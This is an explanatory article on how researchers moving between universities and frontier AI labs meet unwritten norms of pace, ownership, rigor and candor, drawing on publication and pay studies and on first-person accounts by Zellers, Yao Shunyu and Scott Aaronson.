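# How Researchers Who Move Between Universities and Frontier AI Labs Meet and Learn Unwritten Norms

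## Background: universities, frontier labs and unwritten norms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading examples. Many of their researchers trained in universities, and some hold posts at both a university and a lab or move between the two more than once. Those who move encounter expectations about how fast to work, who should take charge of a task, how much proof a result needs and how openly to disagree. Few of these expectations appear in a contract or staff handbook. Newcomers learn them from colleagues, a process sociologists call socialization.

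An unwritten norm is an expectation that no rule states but that colleagues enforce through approval, promotion or exclusion. Enforcement separates a norm from a habit. For example, if half a team eats lunch together, that is only a habit unless those who stay away face some consequence, such as no longer hearing about new projects. Written rules and unwritten norms often apply to the same thing. A university may require in writing that a doctoral thesis be original, while its professors rely on a shared sense of how much original work is enough.

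Some of what makes a researcher valuable to a lab is also unwritten. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that the most coveted people bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, which a rival cannot get from papers or code. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* says that research programs also depend on trust and on teams that stay together for long periods. Both claims are reporters' generalizations, not attributed to any named researcher, but they help explain why a newcomer cannot learn how a lab works just by reading about it.

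### Research in a university

A university research group in computer science usually consists of a professor and some doctoral students, each with a project. The student agrees on a topic with the professor, who acts as adviser, and has to turn it into a thesis that examiners accept as the student's own contribution. In the United States this can take up to seven years, on a stipend of about $40,000 a year (Sternlicht, 2025, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*).

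Along the way the student publishes papers. In most of computer science, the first author listed did most of the work and the last is the adviser. Hiring committees look for first-authored papers when they judge what a candidate can do alone. Mathematicians and economists usually list authors alphabetically, so a newcomer from one of those fields has to learn what the order means in computer science.

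Before a paper counts as published, it goes through peer review, in which researchers outside the project read the manuscript and advise an editor or committee. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by a former associate editor of the international relations journal *Security Studies*, describes the steps. The editor-in-chief first rejects manuscripts that do not merit review. These "desk rejections" rose to 75% of submissions at that journal after a surge of manuscripts, many of them apparently AI-generated. The rest go to reviewers, and an editor then weighs their reports, which sometimes contradict each other. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences with fixed deadlines, and they often post manuscripts online before anyone has reviewed them. In both fields, reviewers can ask for more evidence.

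Money comes largely from grants, which the professor has to win by submitting proposals to government agencies, foundations or companies. OhmyNews' *대학생 없는 대학, 대학원생 없는 대학원*, an opinion piece about South Korea, repeats a joke that a science professor is like the owner of a small firm struggling to make payroll. It also reports complaints that seeking funding takes more time than research or supervision. A new professor in the United States is also on probation, commonly for about six years, until senior colleagues and outside referees decide whether to grant tenure, a permanent post from which the university can dismiss the holder only for serious cause. Defenders of tenure value it because it lets professors take up slow or unpopular work.

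### Research in a frontier lab

The main product of a frontier lab is a model, which no one person could build. Separate groups prepare the data, write the training code, keep the machines running and test the result. They share a stock of specialized chips, so whoever allocates computing time strongly influences which experiments are run. Work leads up to a model's release much as a student's year leads up to a conference deadline, except that hundreds of people may share the date.

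AI companies have far more resources than universities. According to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, a university project may have to wait for a grant, then equipment, then engineers and finally computing time, whereas a researcher inside an AI company can use large models directly. The Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez doubted that colleagues would come back for the same reason, saying that after working with industry's resources, it would be hard to return to graduate students with very limited equipment. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays his remarks from The Information, a technology news site.

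Staff also work with models that outsiders have not seen. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and his co-author Bharat Chandar write that staff are months ahead of the public. They also cite OpenAI's figures, which show AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day the median OpenAI researcher works. OpenAI measured this itself, but if the figure is even roughly right, researchers there spend part of their day directing software that university colleagues do not have.

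Results inside a lab circulate first as internal documents, which colleagues read, comment on and act on. Many never leave the company. A researcher who wants to publish goes through publication review, the company's internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form a paper may appear. When Google, Facebook and Uber began hiring academics in earnest in the early 2010s, they kept a culture of open publication, and in 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Competition has since ended much of this openness, according to an article in The Atlantic cited by De Agostini (2026) in *Intelligenza artificiale*, and the papers that do appear are more often about safety than about the abilities of the most advanced models. Researchers who move permanently from universities to industry also write 65% fewer papers a year, according to *Attention and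 money is all you need*, a summary from the University of Chicago.

DeepMind developed AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, much as a university might, by building a team around one clear problem and backing it for years. Then, within about a year, the company gave most of the original authors new assignments, some on research agents built on Google's Gemini models and others on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 爱范儿. Pushmeet Kohli, the Google vice president in charge of this work, replied that the science teams had widened their scope and not changed direction. Under either account, the company decided what the researchers would work on next. A doctoral student can lose an adviser or a grant, but management does not normally move the student to another thesis.

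However, the same OhmyNews piece also describes university laboratories that are not built around the independent student. They aim for large papers in leading journals, and a student there may repeat one narrow task for years and learn little about running a project. A frontier lab's division of labor may be more familiar to someone from such a group than to someone who wrote a thesis nearly alone.

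### Speed, ownership, rigor and candor

Speed means how soon colleagues expect work to produce a usable result, and how readily they drop plans for better ones. A doctoral student whose new training method gives weak results may well spend months finding out why, because an explanation of the failure could become a thesis chapter. In a frontier lab, she might learn on a Tuesday that another team's method works better, and her teammates would expect her to be using it by the end of the week. She would probably write only a short internal note about the method she abandoned. Such rapid changes of plan can surprise a newcomer more than the hours do.

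Ownership concerns who is expected to start a piece of work, finish it, and take the credit or blame. At a university, the author list settles much of this. If a data-preparation script breaks, the student whose paper depends on it fixes it. In a lab, colleagues may expect whoever notices the fault to get it fixed, even if another team wrote the script, and that person won't be credited on an author list. Responsibility can also come much earlier in a lab. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, took over that team six months after finishing his doctorate, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. At that stage, many academic scientists are starting a temporary post in a professor's group.

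Rigor here means how much evidence a result needs before colleagues act on it or publish it. Acting and publishing have separate thresholds, and universities and frontier labs differ in which one people meet day to day. If a chart compares two training methods using one run of each, a conference reviewer will probably ask for repeated runs, more comparison methods and tests that remove one component at a time. A lab colleague who only has to choose what to try next may accept the chart as it is, since a wrong guess will show up in the following experiment. Acting on less evidence in this case doesn't mean the colleague has lower standards, because the same person may demand far more evidence than any reviewer would before using the method in a training run that ties up a large part of the company's chips.

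Candor is how openly staff may disagree, inside the organization and in public. A professor can tell a colleague at a seminar that an experiment proves nothing, then post the same criticism online. A lab researcher might object just as bluntly in a comment on an internal document but say nothing outside. In Sternlicht's article, Luís Amaral, a professor at Northwestern University, criticized AI companies' claims and OpenAI's leadership by name. An OpenAI employee could hardly have done that so casually. But Amaral was not criticizing his own employer, and a student who depends on an adviser's letters of recommendation may be more guarded than either a professor or a lab employee.

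### The moves, by date

Published accounts of these norms come from people who moved at different times, into companies that were themselves changing.

- 2013 and 2014: Google buys DNNresearch, a company less than a year old with no product and three members, the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Hinton keeps his university post while working at Google, whose deep learning group was Google Brain. The next year DeepMind, a London lab by then under Google's ownership, hires the seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, three of whom remain Oxford professors. 이, in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, recounts both deals.
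- 2015: Sutskever leaves Google to co-found OpenAI and becomes its chief scientist.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
- April 2023: Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, so that researchers on both sides acquire new colleagues and new habits without changing employer.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, a group for controlling AI systems smarter than people that OpenAI had announced in July 2023. OpenAI dissolves the team the same month.
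- 2026: Professors join in larger numbers. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California goes to Google DeepMind in March and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli to Anthropic in July, by 张's account. The economists Anton Korinek and Alex Imas go to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026).
- June and July 2026: Senior staff change labs. Noam Shazeer leaves Google DeepMind for OpenAI and Jumper leaves it for Anthropic; Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly returns to OpenAI.

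Jain went on industrial leave, which lets a professor work at a company and keep the university post. Older arrangements let established academics split their week between the two, and professors who spoke to Sternlicht disagreed about whether companies still offer them as often. Anasse Bari of New York University thought that companies now pay for full-time commitment, while others had seen no change. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. If he is right, accounts of arriving at a lab will stay more common than accounts of returning to a university, and researchers comparing the two will describe academia largely from memory.

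### Three filters on published accounts

Published accounts of life inside a lab depend on who chooses to write, when in the job they write, and what their contracts let them say. Any of these can make an account misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

Most people who change jobs publish nothing about it. According to De Agostini's summary, The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four AI companies, probably an undercount. Ten essays from that group would represent at most one in eight of them, and probably not a typical sample, because people write when they want to recruit, warn or justify a decision. Frazier and Chandar wrote to explain why they had stayed in universities while friends and colleagues left, but Barret Zoph's second departure from OpenAI was still unexplained when Axios reported it in June 2026. If nine recruits in ten find a lab's pace ordinary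 and only the tenth, who finds it alarming, posts about it, readers will think alarm is the usual reaction. Readers can also get too favorable an impression when only enthusiasts write.

Writers notice different things about a workplace depending on when they write. In their first weeks, they notice norms that longer-serving colleagues no longer think about, but cannot yet tell a company's norm from one manager's preference. After two years they can, but they may have stopped noticing the norm. People who are leaving look back over the whole job and choose what to remember. Jumper's farewell post thanked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for having taken "a real chance" on him. That happened early in a stay of almost nine years, so readers cannot infer from it that the company was giving large projects to new graduates in 2026. By the end, Jumper was working on AI coding tools,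 according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mint.

Contracts can limit what researchers say publicly about a lab. Employees commonly promise to keep company information confidential, and some have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. If a departing researcher posts warmly about colleagues and gives no reason for leaving, readers can't tell from the wording whether the researcher had no complaints or had serious ones that a contract forbade airing. The post is therefore not reliable evidence of candor inside the lab.

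Confidentiality also makes accounts less detailed even when they contain no criticism. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. A researcher comparing two labs they have worked at has good reason to leave out project names, team sizes and computing budgets, which another researcher would need to check the comparison.

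## What career records and surveys show about scientists who join firms

Sociologists and economists were asking whether scientists keep university habits inside a company long before frontier AI labs existed. Many started from a 1942 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*, in which he argued that scientists hold one another to four norms. Universalism means judging a claim on its evidence, whoever makes it. Communism, which later writers often call communalism, means that findings belong to all scientists, so a discoverer owns only the credit and should not keep results secret. Disinterestedness means not distorting the work to one's own advantage. Organized skepticism means testing every claim before accepting it, even one from an eminent colleague.

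Merton inferred these norms, which no code of conduct contained, from what scientists praised and from their anger when somebody broke one. Similar anger broke out in AI research after December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, co-lead of an ethics team at Google Brain, lost her job following a dispute with senior managers over a conference paper on the risks of large language models. Within two months, nearly 7,000 people had signed a letter supporting her, including 2,695 Google employees, according to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021). The letter suggests that many Google employees expected the company to let its researchers publish critical work, though some signers may have cared more about how Google treated her than about the paper.

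Outbursts like that are too rare to show how scientists behave in general. Publishing is routine and leaves records, so most of the large studies have focused on Merton's norm of communism and much less on his other three norms.

### The price of permission to publish

If scientists in firms care about publishing, they should accept lower pay in exchange for permission to publish. Comparing salaries across firms is a poor test of this, because the best scientists can demand both high pay and freedom to publish. Jobs that allow publishing could therefore pay more even if every scientist would give up money for that freedom.

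In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several offers at once. He compared the offers each person received, a method economists call a researcher fixed effect, so that differences in ability between people would not distort the results. In the working-paper version, firms that let employees publish offered 25% less on average than firms that did not.

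The negative relationship between salary and permission to publish held when Stern left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person. One would expect this if differences in scientists' ability had obscured the lower pay that comes with permission. Anyone who looks only at average salaries could therefore miss the relationship.

The discount does not show that the biologists shared Merton's view of secrecy. A scientist might take the lower offer because they think findings belong to everyone, or only because they want a publication list good enough to get back into a university. Companies can use either motive to attract scientists. Jurowetzki and colleagues write that technology companies do basic research partly because the chance to publish helps them recruit people who want academic esteem.

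### How far the two kinds of science differ

Some scholars describe academic and industrial science as having conflicting "institutional logics", or shared ideas about what the work is for and how people should do it. Others have long replied that the sharp contrast exists only in theory. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, noted that there was little large-scale evidence for either view and proposed comparing the sectors on several dimensions separately.

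The published version, *Conflicting Logics?* (2013), compares academic and industrial science on four dimensions: the nature of the work, such as whether it is basic or applied; the workplace, including pay and independence; what scientists want from a job, among other characteristics; and how they disclose results. Sauermann and Stephan used survey data on more than 5,000 research-active scientists and concluded that talk of conflicting logics exaggerates the gap between the sectors and misses much of the variety within each.

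In a personal account of a move, it can be hard to tell the effect of the new employer from the effect of the new kind of work. Suppose a theorist leaves a university for a company and spends her days making training code run faster. She may attribute every surprise to "industry", although a move to an applied engineering group on her old campus would have produced some of the same surprises. An account from someone who did similar research in both places would help separate the two effects.

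### The Census-linked study of AI researchers

*Attention and money is all you need*, a March 2026 working paper by the economists Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag, estimates that AI researchers publish 65% fewer papers a year after moving to industry. The economists matched authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, to confidential Census Bureau employment records, which give each worker's employer and earnings every quarter. This let them follow about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. To count as an AI researcher, a person had to have published most often in artificial intelligence or one of six related fields, such as computer vision or data science.

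Census employment records show where researchers work for as long as an employer pays them. Earlier work relied on the affiliations listed on papers, so it lost track of people when they stopped publishing.

Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved to industry with those who moved from one academic employer to another. They chose this comparison because everyone in both groups had been willing to change jobs, which people who stay put may not be. They compared people of the same age and field in the same years, using moves made from 2004 to 2018. A move to industry counted only if the person had spent the previous four years in academia and the next four outside it, so the estimate excludes anyone who tried a company for two years and then returned to a university.

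By the third year after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing 65% less than the comparison group, after adjusting for the difference between the groups before the move. The paper also gives the figure as 64% and 63%, but its regression estimate works out at just under 65%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 71%.

A researcher who wrote four papers a year, and would have kept up that pace at another university, would be publishing 1.4 papers a year (4 × 0.35) by her third year in industry. The table shows each year's estimates applied to her and to the average person who moved to industry, who had been writing 2.09 papers a year.

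| Time since the move | Fall in papers, relative to academic movers | Starting from 4 papers a year | Starting from 2.09 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | 25% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| One year | 49% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Two years | 59% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Three years | 65% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Over these four years she would publish about eight papers instead of sixteen. The fall is probably gradual because papers begun at the university keep coming out after the author leaves. Many people stop publishing for a year or more. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from a starting 65%.

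Patents, by contrast, rose by 530%, from an average of 0.06 a year per person before the move to industry to about 0.38 after it. This estimate is much less precise than the one for papers. The figures imply that the average mover lost about 1.35 papers a year and gained about 0.3 patents. Most of the effort that once went into papers presumably went into things that neither database contains, such as code, products and internal documents.

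The fall in papers could have several causes. A company may forbid publication, or its review process may take so long that researchers give up. The work may be something no journal would want, like keeping a large training run from crashing. Or colleagues may not care about papers, so a researcher with full permission to publish sees no reason to spend three weeks on a manuscript. Only the last of these is an unwritten norm, but all of them would produce the same drop in a publication count. The count also doesn't show whether the drop surprised anyone, since some people may have left universities because they were tired of writing papers.

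### Pay, and who goes back

Three years after the move, earnings in the industry group had risen 63% relative to those in the comparison group. Among scientists in all fields, the figure was 23%. Both figures measure differences in earnings growth, not in pay levels. The averages in the appendix imply that, before moving, people who went to industry earned about 37% less than those who took another academic job, so a relative gain of 63% would bring them roughly level. Their low pay before the move suggests that many were doctoral students or junior staff, for whom the industry job was also their first well-paid one.

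Industry pays top AI researchers much more than academia does. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of earners among AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. In academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap widened from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The gap was smaller but still large at the top 10% threshold, which in 2021 was about $517,000 in industry and $186,000 in academia. These figures exclude unexercised stock options and capital gains, which could be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company.

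Akcigit and colleagues' finding that researchers earn more and publish less does not confirm Stern's result that companies pay extra to make up for secrecy. Stern could compare several offers to the same biologist, whereas Akcigit and colleagues had data only on the jobs people took. Companies in the field they studied were also bidding for scarce skills and would have raised pay whatever their publication rules.

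About 70% of those who left academia were still in industry five years later. As many as three in ten may have gone back to academia, where they could compare the two from recent experience. The publication estimate excludes anyone who returned within four years, so it describes people who settled in industry. Those who went back may have published more while they were away, if only to stay employable at a university, or they may have returned because they could not publish.

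### How well the figures fit a frontier lab

In this study, "industry" means any employer other than a college, university or business and computer training school. A computer vision researcher who goes to a hospital or a bank counts as moving to industry. Researchers over 45 who left academia often went into health care.

The dates are a bigger obstacle to applying the study to frontier labs. The last moves in the publication estimate were in 2018, when OpenAI was three years old, and the data end in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. Nobody in the estimate joined a company that was already selling a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people and competing with two or three rivals to build the next model. The study also covers only employment in the United States, which excludes DeepMind's London staff.

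The growth in departures after 2017 was in moves to large, older companies rather than start-ups. Among AI researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moving to companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The rate for all other companies, which would have included OpenAI, stayed at 2.6%. Some of the rise may be due to how companies were categorized, since Google, founded in 1998, reached the 20-year mark in 2018.

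At least one large AI company was publishing heavily in those years. Jurowetzki and colleagues counted papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, splitting credit for each paper among its authors. Google ranked first with 167 papers and Stanford second with 82. An academic who joined Google's research staff in 2016 may have noticed little change in how often colleagues published, while one who joined a bank may have stopped publishing altogether. The average fall of 65% includes both kinds of move. Because the leading labs have become more secretive, the fall for someone joining one in 2026 could well be steeper, particularly for work on the most capable models, but the Census data cannot confirm this.

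Jurowetzki and colleagues instead studied the influence of researchers who moved from universities to companies. They identified these moves from the affiliations listed on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. About 10% of the researchers they followed had moved. They paired each one with a similar researcher who stayed in academia, matching on field, gender, publications, citations and career length. They then assigned the one who stayed an artificial moving date and compared how the pair's citations ranked before and after it.

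Researchers' citations rose at first after they moved to industry, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed. Those who worked on deep learning, or whose papers had more impact on average, were more likely to move. The early rise might come from better computing resources or from the attention that a famous employer attracts. The later decline fits with the fall in papers, since publishing less leaves less new work for others to cite.

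These results are weaker evidence about what happens after a move, because the study tracked researchers through affiliations in published papers and so could follow only those who kept publishing. However, it compared movers with people who stayed, while Akcigit and colleagues compared them with other movers. Both found that researchers' presence in the open literature shrinks with time in industry, so the pattern is less likely to be the result of one choice of comparison group.

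### Professors who joined labs in 2026

Counts of the recent moves come from journalists and are rough. According to De Agostini, The Atlantic's figure of more than 80 professors covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. It includes people who arrived years ago, so it is not the number who left universities in 2026. It also combines professors who resigned with those who can still go back.

The Information gave no total, but according to 张 it named four professors who joined leading AI companies between January and July. Rahul Jain is on industrial leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta, and it was unclear whether he would keep teaching or take full leave. 张 does not mention whether Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who also joined Meta, or the physicist Maissam Barkeshli kept their university posts.

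*AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review, names four more professors, all of whom are on leave: the economists Chad Jones, Alex Imas and Anton Korinek and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. So at least five of these eight professors kept a university post, and none is reported to have resigned. We can't estimate what proportion of the 80 or more kept a post from eight people chosen by reporters, but these cases are reason enough not to describe the moves as a wave of resignations.

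Even if the Census data ran to 2026, they would not distinguish a professor on unpaid leave at a lab from one who had resigned, because Akcigit and colleagues assigned each person to the job that paid the most. They found that part-time arrangements were growing, with 11.5% of academic AI researchers holding a second job outside academia in 2017 to 2021, up from 9.9% in 2001 to 2016. The true share is probably higher, because the records omit most consulting fees. The professors Sternlicht interviewed disagreed about whether companies still offer such arrangements, but these figures cannot settle that question because the professors were talking about the years after ChatGPT.

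Being on leave could affect what a professor notices in a lab and is willing to write about it. A professor who expects to be teaching again in two years has a reason to keep publishing and may treat the lab's customs as those of a place he is visiting. Having a post to return to might make him franker in public, unless he hopes the lab will keep him. Joey Gonzalez predicts that most colleagues on leave will stay in industry, and the Census study gives this some support, since 70% of the people in it stayed. But most of those people were probably younger than the professors he had in mind, and fewer of them would have had tenure to give up.

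Professors are a small share of the researchers who move to firms. In the Census study, AI researchers under 40 left academia at about six times the rate of older ones. According to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by 爱范儿, the share of new AI PhDs who went to companies rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share who went to academia fell from 41.6% to 20%. Most of these new graduates have no university post to go to. They can compare a lab with life as a doctoral student, but most have never run a research group, won a grant or sat on a tenure committee.

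## Accounts by researchers who came from universities

As Rowan Zellers finished his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2022, he applied for professorships and spoke with more than 160 professors during his interviews. He then turned down all his university offers and signed with OpenAI. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, he explains how he came to a decision he had not expected to make.

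### Paper counts and expensive systems

Zellers works on multimodal AI, which handles images and other kinds of data as well as text. Midway through his doctorate he chose to prepare for an academic career, partly because it let him postpone the final decision. The common wisdom was that moving from academia to industry is easier than moving back. He most wanted to do basic research and mentor junior researchers, and he believed universities did this while companies turned the results into products. His search for internships had not changed that view. Most industry teams he knew of worked on either language or vision, and he wanted to work on both.

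The interviews made him doubt that he could do this research as a professor. He estimated that building a system and showing that it improves with scale might take years of a graduate student's time and more than $100,000 in computing, and he thought both figures were rising exponentially. For comparison, $100,000 would cover a typical $40,000 doctoral stipend for two and a half years.

No rule forbids such projects, but a group that takes them on cannot write many papers. A student who spent three years on a single large system would have one paper, while a classmate who finished two smaller studies a year would have six. Zellers did not think paper counts should be the goal, but he knew many academics who treated them as an objective measure. Professors also need papers to support grant proposals, to present at conferences and to help their students get internships.

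He also saw a conflict over ownership. A professor succeeds partly by helping each student develop a separate line of research, so that the student can become a professor elsewhere, but building a large system requires several people to work on the same thing. If four students build one model together, a hiring committee will find it hard to tell what any of them could do alone.

Zellers saw other academics respond to these costs by building on models others had trained. He would have come up for tenure in about seven years, and he wondered whether any academics would still be working in his area by then. He would probably have had to change his research direction, and he says that not wanting to was probably the main reason he chose industry. Figures reported by 爱范儿 support his forecast. In the early 2010s, academic labs working alone developed about 65% of large machine learning models.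 In the 2020s their share fell below 10%, and by 2022 companies working alone were producing about 81% of the most advanced models.

Academics often give freedom as the main reason to prefer a university. Zellers agreed that professors can in theory choose any problem, but thought that too little money, the wrong incentives or an unsupportive department could make that freedom worthless. He assumed that any company lab would let him work on what he cared about only if it fitted the product, and he accepted this because his interests matched OpenAI's. But a company can change its plans, as happened when Google DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold team to other work.

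Zellers would probably respond to that risk by changing employers. He distinguishes "job security" from "profession security". Tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss, but academic jobs are so difficult to get that a professor may be stuck when administrators add duties or cut pay. An AI researcher in industry has less protection in any one job but can find another more easily. This was true of his field in 2022, and he did not claim it held elsewhere.

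Zellers also turned down a compromise that he says is common in his area, in which a new professor accepts a university's offer but works in industry for a year before starting. During that year, he could have continued his research and recruited students. But he was afraid that he would not want to leave industry afterward, and that the university would have lost a valuable hiring slot. He could have signed anyway, and his reluctance shows how seriously he took his obligation to the people who had argued for hiring him.

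Zellers wrote after half a year at OpenAI, but deliberately described how things had looked to him in late spring 2022, before ChatGPT. He says that his thinking about research had changed since then, and leaves the changes for another post. He therefore writes much more about the professor's job he declined than about the job he took. He says only that at OpenAI he was working in a team, mentoring junior researchers and using ample resources on hard problems. He was also happy to be living in San Francisco, near his and his partner's parents, which would have made almost any employer there more attractive.

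### A physicist's year at Anthropic

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who shares his name with a former OpenAI researcher, left a postdoctoral post at Berkeley and joined Anthropic on October 1, 2024. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, he says he meant to write a short article about the change soon afterwards but was too busy. He got to it only after resigning on September 19, 2025, when he had a week off before joining Google DeepMind.

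Yao left theoretical physics because he thought it offered young people too few opportunities. The field had gone many years without enough new experiments, so theorists had no objective way to judge whether work mattered or to settle disagreements. He considered quantum computing but thought progress there depended mainly on better experimental hardware. In AI, he could run experiments straight away.

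He compares the state of AI to the study of heat in the 17th century. Robert Boyle found that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Nobody then knew what heat was, but regularities like this one later helped engineers design heat engines. In AI, scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing. Researchers rely on them even though no accepted theory explains how large neural networks behave.

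A theoretical physicist would usually want to derive a result from deeper principles, but Yao describes a field where a regularity is useful if it holds up across systematic experiments. He presents this as familiar from the history of physics, not as a lower standard of rigor. He also thought that steady progress on large models increasingly depended on systematic research. Someone who expected a lab to work by trial and error might be surprised by how much of a physicist's training still applied.

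The speed did surprise Yao, who calls AI "insanely fast" relative to physics and says he was astonished, looking back, at how much had happened in a year. When he arrived, Anthropic was starting research for the model it released the following February as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time he left, it had reached version 4.5. He found it exciting that his research immediately affected what a leading model could do, especially after working in a field where theorists might never see their ideas tested. His post supports the general claim about pace, but it has no details about deadlines or abandoned plans that would show what colleagues expected from week to week.

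He says he also left Anthropic because it had been his first and only job in AI, and he did not want one company's way of working to bias what he knew. This worried him more because researchers no longer write papers about core research, by which he seems to mean the work that makes the main models better. While a physicist can learn how a rival group works by reading its papers, an AI researcher may have to change employers to learn how others work if the important results stay inside companies.

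Yao's remark helps a little to explain why researchers publish less after moving to industry. He describes a category of work in which people no longer usually write papers, but he does not say whether Anthropic forbade them or people had stopped wanting to write them.

By his own rough estimate, about 40% of his decision to leave came from his strong disagreement with Anthropic's public statements about China, including one that called it an "adversarial nation". He believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description but still saw no way to stay. The other 60% mostly involved internal information that he could not reveal, so by his account China was not the main reason he left. His post does not show whether he raised the objection with managers before resigning, so it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic tolerated disagreement.

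He had just left Anthropic for a competitor but still considered it one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. He had little obvious reason to flatter the company, so his recommendation is more credible than similar praise from a current employee.

### Two years on leave from Texas

Scott Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, studies quantum computing and computational complexity, or how much computing problems require. Readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He replied that he would need a specific technical question that interested him and might have an answer. Jan Leike of OpenAI read the exchange and asked whether he was serious. In June 2022, the week before he started, Aaronson announced in his blog post *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work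 at OpenAI. He planned to work mostly from home in Texas and keep 30% of his time for his students, his postdocs and the quantum research center he ran.

Aaronson had no project yet when he joined OpenAI. He had spent a week meeting AI safety researchers around San Francisco and was surprised that they were more enthusiastic than he was about the relevance of complexity theory. He listed some questions he might work on: how much data a learner needs when one wrong query could be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output and how hard that explanation is to compute, and how a weaker system could check the work of a stronger one. Few new employees could start with such an indefinite plan, and OpenAI seems to have offered him nearly the freedom of a visiting professor.

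Watermarking was not on this list, but two years later Aaronson described it as his main unfinished business. A language model usually chooses each next word at random from several likely ones. Watermarking uses a secret key to steer those choices, leaving a statistical pattern that readers cannot see but someone with the key can detect. In the comments on his May 2024 post *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson told a reader that a properly working watermark would not affect the experience of using ChatGPT, and would only make it easier for others to find out whether someone had used it.

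OpenAI had still not deployed the watermark. Aaronson mentioned a long delay but did not say who or what caused it. He was pleased that interest had recently risen at OpenAI and other companies, and among legislators in the United States and Europe. He intended to spend his last months at OpenAI helping to deploy the watermark.

Yao's work reached a model immediately, while Aaronson's waited. They worked at different companies, but the type of work probably mattered too. Yao was improving what a model could do, which every lab wants. A watermark doesn't benefit ordinary users, and some, such as students handing in generated essays, would prefer not to have it. A newcomer who has heard that labs move fast may be surprised that this applies mainly to results that somebody in charge of the product wants.

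Aaronson had asked in 2022 whether OpenAI was hiring him just so it could say that he was working on the problem. He could not prove otherwise and said that people would have to judge him by his work. In 2024 a commenter called hnau raised the same suspicion, writing that technology companies often keep "science projects" to placate respected technical staff, and that if Aaronson could not tell which project at OpenAI served that purpose, it might be his own. The delay to the watermark could support this explanation, but OpenAI may also have taken the idea seriously and worried about losing customers.

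Aaronson wrote that everyone he met in his two years at OpenAI was earnest about the company's mission, and that he never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took the talk of safety seriously. He acknowledged that he had mostly met people who cared about safety.

A commenter, John Schilling, replied that cynical managers would never have let him into such a room or spoken candidly to someone like him. Aaronson answered that he could not rule this out but that a simpler explanation was more likely. He thought almost everyone at OpenAI believed in building AI that would benefit humanity, though they disagreed widely about what this meant in practice. He also said that he knew most of the people who had recently left and had spoken to many of them since, and that their view of the leaders' motives was closer to his than to Schilling's.

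The conversations with former employees are better evidence than Aaronson's impressions from the office, because people who have left no longer need to impress their managers, though some may still have had contracts or shares to protect. Even if everyone was sincere, Aaronson accepted that outsiders could fairly ask whether well-meaning people would still act well under bad incentives. He did not know how much of the company's computing power should go to alignment research.

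He does describe one lesson about what it took to change colleagues' minds. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. After watching a warning without public evidence fail, Aaronson concluded that AI companies would never slow down just because people worried about safety had "bad vibes". He thought only dramatic evidence, from the real world or a controlled experiment, would persuade them, so he came to think that research testing models for dangerous capabilities mattered more than he had before.

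Aaronson also thought OpenAI was unusually open about disagreement. He said its current and former leaders argued about ethics on Twitter much as they did in person, and he doubted this was true of many companies its size. He judged OpenAI favorably by the standards of ordinary companies but thought people who feared an AI catastrophe could reasonably demand far more of it. His examples involve leaders, though, and a junior researcher might not feel free to argue with the company in public.

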